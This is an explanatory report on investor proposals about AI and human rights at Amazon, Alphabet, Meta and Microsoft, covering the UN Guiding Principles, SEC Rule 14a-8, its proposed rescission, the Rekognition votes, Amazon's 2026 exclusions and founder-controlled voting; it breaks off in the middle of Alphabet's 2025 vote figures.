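# Shareholder proposals on AI and human rights at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

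## What the proposals ask for and the rules they depend on

A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor makes to a company and that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. The company prints the request in its proxy statement, the document it sends out before the meeting. Since 2019, investors in Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft have used such proposals to ask how the companies' artificial intelligence affects human rights. The proposals, none of which is binding, cover subjects such as advertising systems, facial recognition for police forces and cloud services for armies.

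Investors base most of their requests in these proposals on a United Nations standard on business and human rights. They get space in the proxy statement under Rule 14a-8, a regulation written by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule.

### One request to Alphabet

A typical proposal appears in *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices*, an entry in the resolution database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. In a single paragraph beginning "Resolved", the filers ask Alphabet's board to publish a human rights impact assessment, which is a study of how a particular product, activity or market affects people's rights. They want an independent third party to assess the actual and potential effects of Google's AI-driven targeted advertising, and they want the assessment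 on Alphabet's website by 1 June 2026.

The paragraph also allows Alphabet to spend only a reasonable amount and to leave out confidential material and anything relevant to litigation or enforcement. That last exemption is wide because Alphabet faces so many lawsuits over its advertising business.

The filers make their case in the supporting statement that follows. Advertising brought in more than 75 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2023. Google promised in its AI Principles to carry out human rights due diligence on new AI products, yet Alphabet announced over 30 new advertising features and products in one quarter of 2024, and shareholders could not tell what checks it had made on them. The filers point to European law on digital services and AI as a source of regulatory risk. They also argue that a technology that reaches billions of people deserves the same treatment as a facial recognition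 algorithm for celebrities, for which Google published a summary of an outside assessment in 2019.

The filers describe discrimination and loss of privacy, but much of their argument is about money, and they end on the "regulatory, legal, financial and reputational risk" to shareholders. They do this partly because pension funds and asset managers cast most of the votes that are open to persuasion. Emphasizing the risk to shareholders also helps the proposal satisfy the SEC's rules.

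The board's reply follows the proposal in the proxy statement. Boards nearly always recommend voting against the proposal, usually arguing that existing policies and reports already cover the subject. The investor has 500 words for the request and supporting statement together, while the board's reply has no word limit.

### What the UN standard expects

The phrase "human rights due diligence" comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The UNGPs are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly, but when a company publicly commits to them, investors can compare its conduct with that commitment.

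Principle 17 describes due diligence as a continuing process, and the next four principles give its steps. Under Principle 18 a company identifies and assesses the harm it may be involved in, drawing on expert advice and consulting the people at risk. Under Principle 19 it acts on what it finds by assigning responsibility, allocating money and changing what it does. Under Principle 20 it tracks whether the action worked, using feedback from the people affected, and under Principle 21 it reports publicly in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate.

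How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. It *causes* harm when its own conduct is enough to produce it, as when its advertising system withholds job advertisements from women although no advertiser asked for that. It should stop such harm. It *contributes* to harm when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it, for example by selling advertisers a tool for excluding people by race. It should then stop its own contribution and use its leverage over the other party to reduce the remaining harm. Harm can also be *directly linked* to a company's products through a business relationship without the company contributing to it, as when a customer causes harm by secretly breaking the terms of a cloud contract. The company is then mainly expected to use its leverage, and it may have to consider ending the relationship.

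The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is important for cloud and AI companies because their customers do most of what the investors object to. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company that knows of a linked harm, and over time takes no reasonable steps against it, may come to be contributing to it. What a company knew, and when, therefore affects its responsibilities.

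Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one, which might mean compensation, an apology or restoring what someone lost. If the harm is only linked to its products, the company has no such responsibility, though it may choose to help.

The Google request is narrow compared with these principles, covering only assessment (Principle 18) and publication (Principle 21). The filers do not ask Alphabet to change anything, consult the people its advertising affects, or compensate anyone. Other investors concentrate on tracking. A proposal due for a vote by Microsoft shareholders on 8 December 2026 requests a report on how effective the company's due diligence is, so it rests mainly on Principles 20 and 21. Requests for remedy are rare, probably in part because a company can more easily exclude a proposal that tells management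 what to do than one that requests a report.

Some filers cite the UNGPs by name. In the 2026 Microsoft proposal, the faith-based investor group IPJC (2026) contrasts Microsoft's stated commitment to the UNGPs with reports of "severe customer misuse". Others use similar language without naming them. In an earlier Microsoft proposal, which appears in PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*, filers asked whether government use of the company's technology "does or can contribute to violations" of rights. The Google filers refer to due diligence throughout but never name its source. Naming the standard gives readers a published test for the eventual report and leaves the company less room to decide what counts as an assessment.

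### From filing to vote

Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, governs when a company must include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. Inclusion spares the shareholder the cost of sending separate voting papers to every other shareholder.

To submit a proposal, an investor must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC adopted these thresholds in 2020. Investors may not pool their holdings to reach them, so each co-filer must qualify alone. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, normally at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, and must keep the shares until the meeting.

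The company may then exclude the proposal if one of the rule's thirteen grounds applies. The most important here is "ordinary business", which covers proposals about the everyday running of the firm, such as which products to sell to whom, and proposals that would micromanage it. Almost any question about an AI product is in some sense about ordinary business, but human rights proposals get through because of an exception for policy issues significant enough to go beyond daily management.

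In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed that exception. Guidance from 2021 had favoured issues with a broad impact on society, whatever their importance to the company. In Staff Legal Bulletin 14M the staff withdrew that guidance and returned to asking whether an issue is significant to the particular company. This test fits poorly with the UN standard, which ranks harms by how severe they are for the people harmed. Advertising easily passes the staff's test at Alphabet, where it supplies most of the revenue, but a surveillance product with small sales could do grave harm and still be treated as a minor issue for the company that sells it.

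Until late 2025, the SEC's staff reviewed disputes over whether companies could omit shareholder proposals. A company that wanted to omit one would send the staff a no-action request, as Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) describes. The investor could respond, and the staff would then say whether they would recommend enforcement action if the company omitted the proposal. Companies followed this process by custom, not because the law required it. When the staff had not replied before the government shutdown of October 2025, Microsoft omitted a proposal for an independent board chairman without their answer, which Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) treated as highly unusual.

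If the proposal survives, shareholders vote. The result is advisory, so a board may lawfully ignore even a majority.

A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as earlier ones that won too little support. The most recent vote must have reached 5 per cent if shareholders voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 per cent if twice and 25 per cent if three or more times. Abstentions do not count, and the company can use this rule only if the most recent vote took place within the past three years. The thresholds date from 2020 and still apply, although the SEC has proposed abolishing the rule.

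### Counting the independent vote

The recorded vote on a proposal may not reflect what outside investors think. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares that carry extra votes, an arrangement called dual-class shares, which gives them strong influence over the result. Investors therefore often calculate an independent vote, which excludes founders and other insiders.

If shareholders cast 100 votes, and a founder casts 60 of them against the proposal while everyone else casts 20 for and 20 against, recorded support is 20 per cent (20 of 100). Independent support, which excludes the founder's votes, is 50 per cent (20 of 40).

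Both figures are correct. The first gives the outcome under the company's voting rules, and the second estimates opinion among shareholders whom the company's managers do not control. Companies report only vote totals, not how each shareholder voted, so anyone calculating the second figure has to decide who counts as an insider and assume that those insiders voted against the proposal.

The SEC's thresholds for resubmitting a proposal are based on all votes cast, including the founder's. If a founder casts 60 of every 100 votes against a proposal, it needs 12.5 per cent of the independent votes to reach the 5 per cent threshold and 62.5 per cent to reach the 25 per cent threshold. A proposal can therefore win a clear majority of outside investors' votes three times in a row and still lose its place on the ballot.

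### The SEC steps back

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to nearly all no-action requests for the coming season. According to Antweil, in *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*, they cited limited resources and the large body of existing guidance. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal still had to notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement. If it also declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, the staff would send a letter saying they had no objection, without checking whether the declaration was right. The only exception was for requests arguing that a proposal was improper under state law.

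That exception lasted nine months. On 14 August 2026 the staff decided to "discontinue responding to Rule 14a-8 no-action requests entirely" (quoted in Deloitte, *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8*, 2026). The staff also stopped issuing no-objection letters that day (Keel, May and colleagues, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026).

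The grounds for excluding a proposal have not changed, and a company that misuses them still breaks the rule. But an investor who wants the rule enforced now has to go to court in practice. A religious order with a few thousand dollars of stock could once answer a company's lawyers by letter at almost no cost, while a federal lawsuit is far more expensive. Amazon was among the companies that left proposals off the ballot in 2026.

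SEC staff also restricted how investors publish their case. An investor who urges others to vote a certain way, without asking for authority to cast their votes, is making an "exempt solicitation". According to Pomerantz (2026), a law firm, investors with more than $5 million of the company's stock must file a notice with the SEC, and since 2018 smaller holders could do so voluntarily. The notice appears on the company's page in the SEC's public database, where other shareholders can easily find it. Since 23 January 2026 the staff have objected to voluntary notices. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) quotes their complaint that people were using these notices mainly for publicity.

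Larger holders can still file these notices. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), from 26 October, is one and supports the Microsoft proposal. The group had to submit it because the co-filers together own more than $5 million of Microsoft stock.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The same day, it separately proposed to end both voluntary and compulsory notices of exempt solicitation. Investors could still write to one another and publish on their own websites, but they could no longer file these notices where other shareholders look for them.

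The SEC's main reason for proposing to rescind Rule 14a-8 is legal. Congress gave the agency power over proxy solicitation in section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but the SEC now believes that power does not extend to deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) says that question belongs to the state where a company is incorporated. Atkins denies any attempt to silence shareholders and argues that merely adjusting the rule would keep the SEC involved in matters of state law.

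The SEC also gives policy reasons for rescinding the rule in a two-page fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). The agency argues that many of the original justifications for the rule have not held up in practice or have weakened over time. It also says that people have used the rule to influence relations between companies and shareholders in unintended ways, and that having a federal rule has discouraged states from developing their own.

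History supports the critics on the question of authority. The rule has been in place for 84 years, and a federal appeals court enforced an early version of it against the Transamerica Corporation in 1947. Today's courts could still read the statute differently.

The critics' other replies concern what would be lost. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points for meetings with Congress by the shareholder advocate James McRitchie, collects many of them. It notes that the SEC expects savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal is associated with an abnormal share-price return of 1.3 per cent. This is a fair answer to an analysis that counts only costs, but a much weaker defence of the proposals on AI.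 The finding covers governance proposals that passed, on matters such as how shareholders elect directors, so we can infer little from it about a request for a human rights report that wins a fifth of the vote.

A second worry is that, without the rule, an investor's right to a place on the ballot would depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without asking shareholders. Atkins welcomes competition between states to attract companies and expects it to produce sensible new rules. Investor advocates expect a "race to the bottom", according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. The advocates have the stronger argument, at least on incentives. A company's board leads any decision to move its legal home, so a state competing for companies has more reason to please boards than to please holders of $2,000 in stock.

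The first detailed state plan is milder than they feared but much stricter than the present rule. A group of Delaware lawyers released the Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft for Revisions to the Delaware Law* (2026) on 9 November, for use if the federal rule disappears. Companies worth $100 billion or more would have to accept up to three non-binding proposals a year. If investors submitted more than three, the places would go to the filers and co-filers with the most stock. Human rights proposals would then compete with proposals on every other subject, and small filers would need large shareholders as co-filers. Neither the state bar nor the legislature has approved the draft yet. It would not apply to Microsoft, which is a Washington State corporation.

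Critics also object to a companion change to Rule 14a-4(c). The change concerns proposals that an investor raises at the meeting but that do not appear on the company's voting card. Management could vote on these proposals with the shares of everyone who returned the card without ticking a box to forbid it. The SEC presents the box as a new choice, since shareholders currently cannot opt out where management has this power. McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent and that most people leave such boxes unticked.

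The SEC has not made any of this final. Public comments closed on 20 November, and on 1 December McRitchie was urging Congress to intervene before the agency's final vote, which could come before the main round of annual meetings in 2027. If the SEC is right about its authority, it cannot keep the rule because of evidence of its benefits, and only Congress could restore a federal right. McRitchie asks for such a law and reports that even some supporters of rescinding the rule want one.

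Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, Holloway (2026) reported on 23 September in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The agreement came out of a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The center is a conservative group with little in common politically with the religious orders behind the human rights proposals, but it files under the same rule and could lose the same access. It has made similar requests to Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are not parties to the settlement.

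## Amazon: facial recognition, cloud customers and proposals kept off the ballot

Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that analyses images and video. It can compare a face with a stored set, such as a police force's mugshots, and return likely matches. By 2019 Amazon had sold it to police in Oregon and Florida. Civil rights groups and hundreds of Amazon employees wanted the company to stop selling it to governments. Shareholders voted on two proposals about the service at the annual meeting on 22 May 2019.

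### A ban and a study

One proposal asked the board to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it "does not cause or contribute to" violations of civil and human rights, according to CNN's *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren't going away*. "Cause" and "contribute" are terms from the UNGPs. The Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment, now called Investor Advocates for Social Justice, led the effort with several orders of Catholic sisters and Azzad Asset Management. The coalition's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), a voluntary notice of exempt solicitation, presented the group's case to other investors.

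Harrington Investments filed the other proposal, which called for an independent study of whether Rekognition threatens privacy and civil rights, and whether it unfairly targets people of colour, immigrants and activists. Open MIC, a non-profit that runs shareholder campaigns on technology, organised the campaign.

Amazon tried to keep both proposals off the ballot, but in April 2019 the SEC ruled that it had to allow the votes. The board then recommended voting against them. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon rejects calls for ban on sales of facial recognition tech* (2019), the board opposed the ban, saying it had not received a "single report" of anyone using Rekognition harmfully. The board conceded that customers could misuse the results, but said they could also misuse laptops and mobile phones, and that this was not a reason to withhold the product.

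This is a weak argument. A police force that misuses a face-matching tool has little reason to tell the supplier, and someone the police wrongly stop may never learn that software picked them out. Under the UNGPs, companies should also look for potential harm before anyone complains. There was already some evidence that the tool could cause harm. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run photos of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested.

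The ban won 2.4 per cent of the vote and the study 27.5 per cent, according to a Reuters report in Oman Observer, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2 per cent of shareholder vote*. Those figures count abstentions as votes not in favour. Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* reports 28 per cent support for the study, or 37 per cent among independent shareholders, excluding the votes of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then chief executive.

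Bezos's votes do not explain the gap in support between the proposed sales ban and the proposed study. Open MIC's figures imply that he cast about a quarter of all the votes, although he controlled only 16 per cent of the stock, because many other shares went unvoted. Removing his votes raises support for the ban from 2.4 per cent to about 3 per cent. Even if every supporter of the ban also voted for the study, more than nine in ten of the votes for the study came from investors who did not vote for the ban.

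Most institutional investors are reluctant to overrule management on what to sell and to whom, so a ban is harder for them to support than a study, which costs little and leaves the decision with the board. The ban's 2.4 per cent vote probably understates how many of them disliked the sales, because doubters could vote for the milder study on the same ballot. Sister Pat Mahoney, whose order backed both proposals, told CNN before the meeting that she aimed to raise awareness among shareholders.

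The gap also affected the proposals' chances of returning to the ballot. *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) gives the resubmission thresholds of the time as 3, 6 and 10 per cent. The proposed ban had too little support to guarantee a second vote. The proposed study easily had enough, and investors based the next four years of their campaign on it.

### From one product to the customers

Investors proposed the study again every year from 2020 to 2023. Under the 2021 proposal, which appears in PRI's *Rekognition*, the study would cover sales to repressive governments and the financial risks to Amazon as well as civil rights.

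A parallel series of proposals dealt with Amazon's customers. In 2022 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood led a proposal on customer due diligence, the checks Amazon makes on who buys its technology and how they use it. In *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022), from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of mainly religious investors, Sister Pat Mahoney argued that supplying governments with mass surveillance tools could make Amazon a contributor to severe abuses. The proposal returned in 2023, and support fell slightly, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023).

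In 2024 the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, a Protestant mission organisation, asked for a report on whether Amazon's technology contracts contribute to human rights violations. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reports the result. The table has dashes in place of lead filers because PRI's database does not name them.

| Year | Request | Lead filer | Support | Source |
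|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Independent study of Rekognition | – | 31.9% | PRI |
| 2021 | Independent study of Rekognition | – | 34.3% | PRI |
| 2022 | Independent study of Rekognition | Harrington Investments | 40.7% | ICCR |
| 2022 | Customer due diligence | Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood | 40.3% | ICCR |
| 2023 | Independent study of Rekognition | – | 37.5% | PRI |
| 2023 | Customer due diligence | – | Slightly below 2022 | Open MIC |
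| 2024 | Report on whether technology contracts contribute to violations | American Baptist Home Mission Societies | 16.8% | Bloomberg Government |
| 2025 | Assessment of the board's oversight of AI and human rights | AFL-CIO | 11.8% of the independent vote | ICCR |

These two proposals were among only five of the fifteen shareholder proposals at the 2022 meeting to reach 40 per cent support. Amazon still did not satisfy the filers, who asked for the same study again in 2023.

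Open MIC offered several explanations for the 2023 dip, which affected nearly every repeat proposal at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. It suspected the companies of privately lobbying large investors, perhaps urging them to abstain, because abstentions on a few proposals were unusually high. This is plausible, but the pattern of abstentions was its only evidence. Open MIC also blamed a US political campaign against environmental and social investing.

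Proposals on warehouse conditions and union rights also lost support in 2024, falling from 44.0 and 38.9 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent each, as GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting* shows. Support for the proposals on technology customers fell much further, by more than half, so a general loss of enthusiasm does not account for the 2024 result. The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, may have made government cloud contracts more divisive, though this is a guess. The filers later lost their place on the ballot because of the low vote in 2024.

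In the 2025 proposal, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked for an independent third party to assess whether Amazon's board and its committees were set up to oversee the human rights risks of AI, and to publish the result. According to GeekWire, the board opposed this and every other shareholder proposal that year, saying Amazon's existing policies and disclosures made them unnecessary.

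On the same independent count, a proposal on warehouse safety won 26 per cent at that meeting, more than twice the AFL-CIO's share. The AFL-CIO's request did not directly address any actual harm. The UNGPs do expect companies to assign responsibility for human rights risks, but an assessor could approve Amazon's committee structure without looking at any contracts, so an investor worried about a particular customer would have learned little from the assessment.

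### Did investors stop the police sales?

On 10 June 2020, two weeks after shareholders voted on the Rekognition study for a second time, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of the service. It said it wanted to give Congress time to pass rules on facial recognition. This is the largest concession Amazon has made on any issue the proposals raised, so it matters whether the investors helped bring it about.

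The shareholder votes mostly cannot explain Amazon's decision in June 2020 to suspend police use of its facial recognition software. The police killing of George Floyd on 25 May had set off protests across the United States. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the facial recognition business, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. The protests can explain all three companies' decisions, while a vote at Amazon's annual meeting could explain only Amazon's. Amazon had also not acted in the year after the first vote, and had continued to oppose the proposed study.

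Investors may still have had some influence. Along with the ACLU, researchers and Amazon's own staff, they had spent two years making Rekognition an embarrassment for the company, which may be why Amazon had a concession to offer when the protests came. We can't separate the investors' influence from that of the other critics.

The moratorium was also much narrower than the 2019 ban, which would have covered every government agency, including the immigration authorities. It required no outside evaluation, and Amazon alone could decide when to lift it.

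Shareholder support for the study rose in both of the next two years, and some investors treated the moratorium as a reason to vote for the study. In a statement published by PRI, the European asset manager Candriam called the moratorium a "de facto admission" that the technology could seriously harm human rights. EFG Asset Management complained on PRI's page for the 2022 vote that Amazon had not explained what it would do if Congress never legislated.

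EFG also cited the UNGPs against Amazon's position that customers are responsible for using facial recognition ethically. EFG was right that responsibility does not rest with the customer alone, but its suggestion that a supplier must *ensure* nobody misuses its technology goes beyond the UNGPs.

Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021, and investors still described it as indefinite before the 2023 vote. Their statements do not show whether it is still in force in December 2026.

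### The proposal on Israel and Homeland Security

By late 2025 the filers' main concern was Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked the board to evaluate and report on whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services matched its published Responsible AI Approach. The proposal's text, in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, let the board decide whether to list "instances of misalignment" and say what it was doing about them.

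The supporting statement focuses on two government customers. One is Israel, which buys cloud services from Amazon and Google under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. The filers cite a 2024 investigation that found Israel had stored large amounts of military and surveillance data on AWS and had sometimes used the service to help with airstrikes that killed civilians. They also cite October 2025 reporting that the contract forbids Amazon from suspending or restricting the service, even if Israel breaks AWS's terms.

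If that reporting is right, the contract is a serious problem under the UNGPs, because a cloud provider's leverage over a customer comes mostly from the threat of cutting off service. Microsoft had been able to withdraw some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025.

The other customer is the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The filers say that AWS hosts many of the databases DHS uses to track and deport immigrants, and that it is due to host HART, a new biometric system that will rely on AI. They add that Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, planned to introduce facial recognition. Ring works extensively with police departments, and a moratorium on one AWS product does not cover it.

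The filers measured Amazon against its own policy and did not name the UNGPs. This makes it harder for the board to reject the standard as an outside one, but Amazon can rewrite the policy. The policy's priorities, which include fairness, privacy and safety, are also vague enough that a company could easily conclude that it meets them.

### Seven exclusions

Shareholders never voted on the proposal. In a letter dated 19 January 2026, Amazon's lawyer Ronald Mueller told the SEC that it dealt with substantially the same subject as the Baptist group's earlier proposals, and that support in the 2024 vote had been too low to allow another. The SEC's staff, who had by then stopped judging such disputes, replied on 30 January that they would not object.

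Amazon probably had the better case on the rule itself. Shareholders had voted on customer due diligence in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and after three recent votes on a subject, a company can exclude a new proposal on it if the last one got less than 25 per cent. The 2024 proposal got 16.8 per cent, which would have been enough if there had been only two votes. The filers could have replied that a report on compliance with an AI policy differs from a report on human rights violations. But both proposals are about Amazon selling technology to governments that may abuse it, and Grogan-Fenn also thought the staff might well have sided with Amazon.

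Amazon has one vote per share, so Bezos's stake does not explain the low support, as a founder's shares can at companies with dual-class stock. If 25 per cent of the votes cast by other shareholders in 2024 had been in favour, he would have had to cast about a third of all votes, all of them against, to bring the total down to 16.8 per cent. By early 2026 he held a little over 9 per cent of the stock.

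Amazon had sought to exclude at least seven proposals by 10 February, and its arguments for excluding some of the others were weaker. It said that James McRitchie's proposal on lobbying would micromanage the company, although a lobbying proposal had won 47 per cent of the vote in 2022. It made the same objection to an Oklahoma state endowment's request for a report on how the company's benefits treat reproductive and gender care. The exclusions therefore affected conservative filers as well as progressive ones.

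In 2019, SEC staff read and rejected Amazon's objections to the Rekognition proposals. In a letter on one of the seven proposals in 2026, the SEC says that, "based solely on" Amazon's own representation, it will not object to the company keeping the proposal off the ballot.

None of the seven proposals reached a vote. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals, on charitable partnerships; data centres and climate; the effects of climate commitments; and an independent chair. There were eighteen in 2023 and eight in 2025.

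### The campaign against four directors

The Baptist group responded by trying to unseat directors. On 20 April 2026 it wrote to Amazon's shareholders with SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and the United for Respect Education Fund. They urged votes against Jonathan Rubinstein, Jamie Gorelick and Andrew Ng, who sat on the board's nominating and governance committee, and Patricia Stonesifer, a former committee member.

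PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) sets out their case. They held the committee mainly responsible for leaving proposals off the ballot and said the board had failed to engage meaningfully with the investors who filed them. They also objected to how long some directors had served: Stonesifer had been on the board since 1997, Rubinstein since 2010 and Gorelick since 2012.

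This was a stronger tactic than filing another proposal. Amazon's directors need a majority of the votes cast in uncontested elections, so a large enough protest vote has consequences that an advisory vote does not.

Amazon defended excluding the Baptist proposal on the legal ground given in its letter. In its proxy statement, it also defended its dealings with investors more broadly, reporting that since the start of 2025 it had engaged with 66 of its 100 largest unaffiliated shareholders and that independent directors had taken part in talks with holders of more than 22 per cent of the stock. This engagement is real, but it does not address the complaint. A Baptist mission society is unlikely to be among Amazon's 100 largest shareholders, and small investors used the ballot because they could not expect a meeting with a director.

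The campaign failed. Every director won a majority at the meeting on 20 May, according to preliminary results in Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026) records that Mirabaud, a Swiss financial group, declared a vote against Rubinstein because the omissions weakened shareholder rights. But NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, backed all four.

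A director can comfortably win a majority even when many shareholders vote against them. In 2022, three public officials who oversee pension money campaigned against another Amazon director, Judith McGrath, over the company's treatment of its workers. The New York City Comptroller's *In a Stinging Rebuke, Amazon Shareholders Vote 27% of Outside Shares* (2022) estimated that 27% of outside shares were voted against her.

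### What is on file for 2027

The Baptist proposal does not appear to have been resubmitted. IPJC's *Alignment Report* (2026), a file dated July 2026, contains the same text, but it looks like an archive copy of the excluded version. A new filing could exist without the public knowing, because filers need not announce their proposals. Amazon usually publishes its proxy statement in the first half of April, which puts the deadline for proposals in the first half of December.

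A similar proposal would meet the same obstacle in 2027, because the SEC's rule counts back by calendar year and the 2024 vote still allows Amazon to exclude it. The filers would have a better chance in 2028, if the rule still exists and Amazon cannot show that the AFL-CIO's 2025 proposal was on the same subject.

SOC Investment Group (2026), a member of the campaign, has already filed a different proposal, which asks Amazon to report the return on its investments in AI data centres, its own models and AI laboratories. The company expects to spend around $220 billion on capital projects that year. The report would show shareholders whether Amazon's AI makes money, but would not cover how Israel or DHS uses it.

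## Alphabet and Meta: votes at companies their founders control

A human rights proposal could in principle win at Amazon, where every share has one vote, but it cannot win at Alphabet or Meta without the founders' support. At the time of the 2026 annual meetings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled 52.9 per cent of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled 60.8 per cent at Meta. These figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which recommends to institutional investors how to vote.

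### Shares with ten votes

The founders own less than 20 per cent of either company by value. They hold a majority of the votes because their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the publicly traded Class A shares carry one. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. Low turnout further increases the founders' share of the votes cast.

Outside shareholders have tried to end this arrangement. In 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.2 per cent of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5 per cent at Meta. Glass Lewis calculates that most outside shareholders supported it at both companies, so it was defeated by the extra votes it would have abolished. Alphabet's board says in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that it reviews the structure every year and that the structure has brought stability.

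Founder control may also explain why these two companies rarely keep proposals off the ballot, since they have less reason to exclude proposals that cannot pass without the founders' support. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in 2026 and Meta filed none, while Amazon filed seven.

### Meta's advertising system

In the 2022 season, Mercy Investments led a proposal asking Meta for an independent human rights impact assessment of its targeted advertising. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2021) lists the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate and NEI Investments as co-filers.

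Meta had already commissioned assessments of its effects in countries such as Myanmar and the Philippines. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their human rights policies, supported the proposal. According to its *Dissecting Big Tech's shareholder showdown*, the assessments barely covered advertising, and Meta had never published data on the advertisements it restricts. This criticism was fair, because a study of one country can easily miss harm from a system that decides which advertisements people see everywhere.

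The proposal won 23.76 per cent of the recorded vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*. Ranking Digital Rights puts support at more than three quarters of the independent vote. That can be right only if insiders cast at least 68 per cent of all votes, which is plausible at a company where one man has most of the votes.

Filers brought similar proposals to a vote again in 2023 and 2024, so Meta had evidently not given them what they wanted. Meta did change part of its advertising system in the meantime, but because of a US Justice Department lawsuit over discrimination in how it delivered housing advertisements. It settled the case in June 2022 and agreed to develop a way of reducing the disparities, under court supervision.

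### Four years of asking Alphabet

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organisation, leads the Alphabet campaign on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) gives the campaign's history.

The first proposal, for the 2022 meeting, concerned Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), Google's plan to sort users of its Chrome browser into groups by browsing history so that advertisers could target each group. Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 and replaced it with another system. The filers, who met the company three times, withdrew their proposal and did not get the assessment they had asked for. They probably deserve little credit for the change, because privacy campaigners had been attacking FLoC since early 2021.

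From 2023 the filers asked about AI-driven advertising as a whole. Alphabet refused to meet them about it in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024 they wrote again, joined by more than 30 institutional investors that together managed over $1.5 trillion. Alphabet replied that it was "unable to accommodate" the request. Eleven investors filed the 2025 proposal, including two Danish pension funds and the Norwegian pension company KLP.

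The board answered the request in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025). It described a human rights programme, overseen by senior managers and the board's audit committee, that advises product teams and carries out due diligence. It also cited specific rules, such as Google's ban in the United States and Canada on targeting job, housing and credit adverts by gender, age or postcode.

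The filers asked whether those safeguards work. SHARE cites a February 2025 *Wired* investigation, which found that one of Google's advertising platforms let companies target lists of people thought to have chronic illnesses or money troubles. Google's published policies appear to ban such lists. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google aimed advertisements at teenagers on YouTube despite its own rules. An outside assessor could have examined how this happened, but the board only restated the policies in its reply.

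By April 2025, Alphabet had shown no sign of commissioning the assessment. SHARE filed a different proposal for 2026, on the board's oversight of AI.

### How outside shareholders voted in 2025

The independent vote has to be estimated from Alphabet's totals. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports 1,783.6 million votes for the advertising proposal and 10,696.1 million against, or 14.29 per cent support. The proxy statement lists 855.8 million Class B shares, which carry 8,557.5 million votes.

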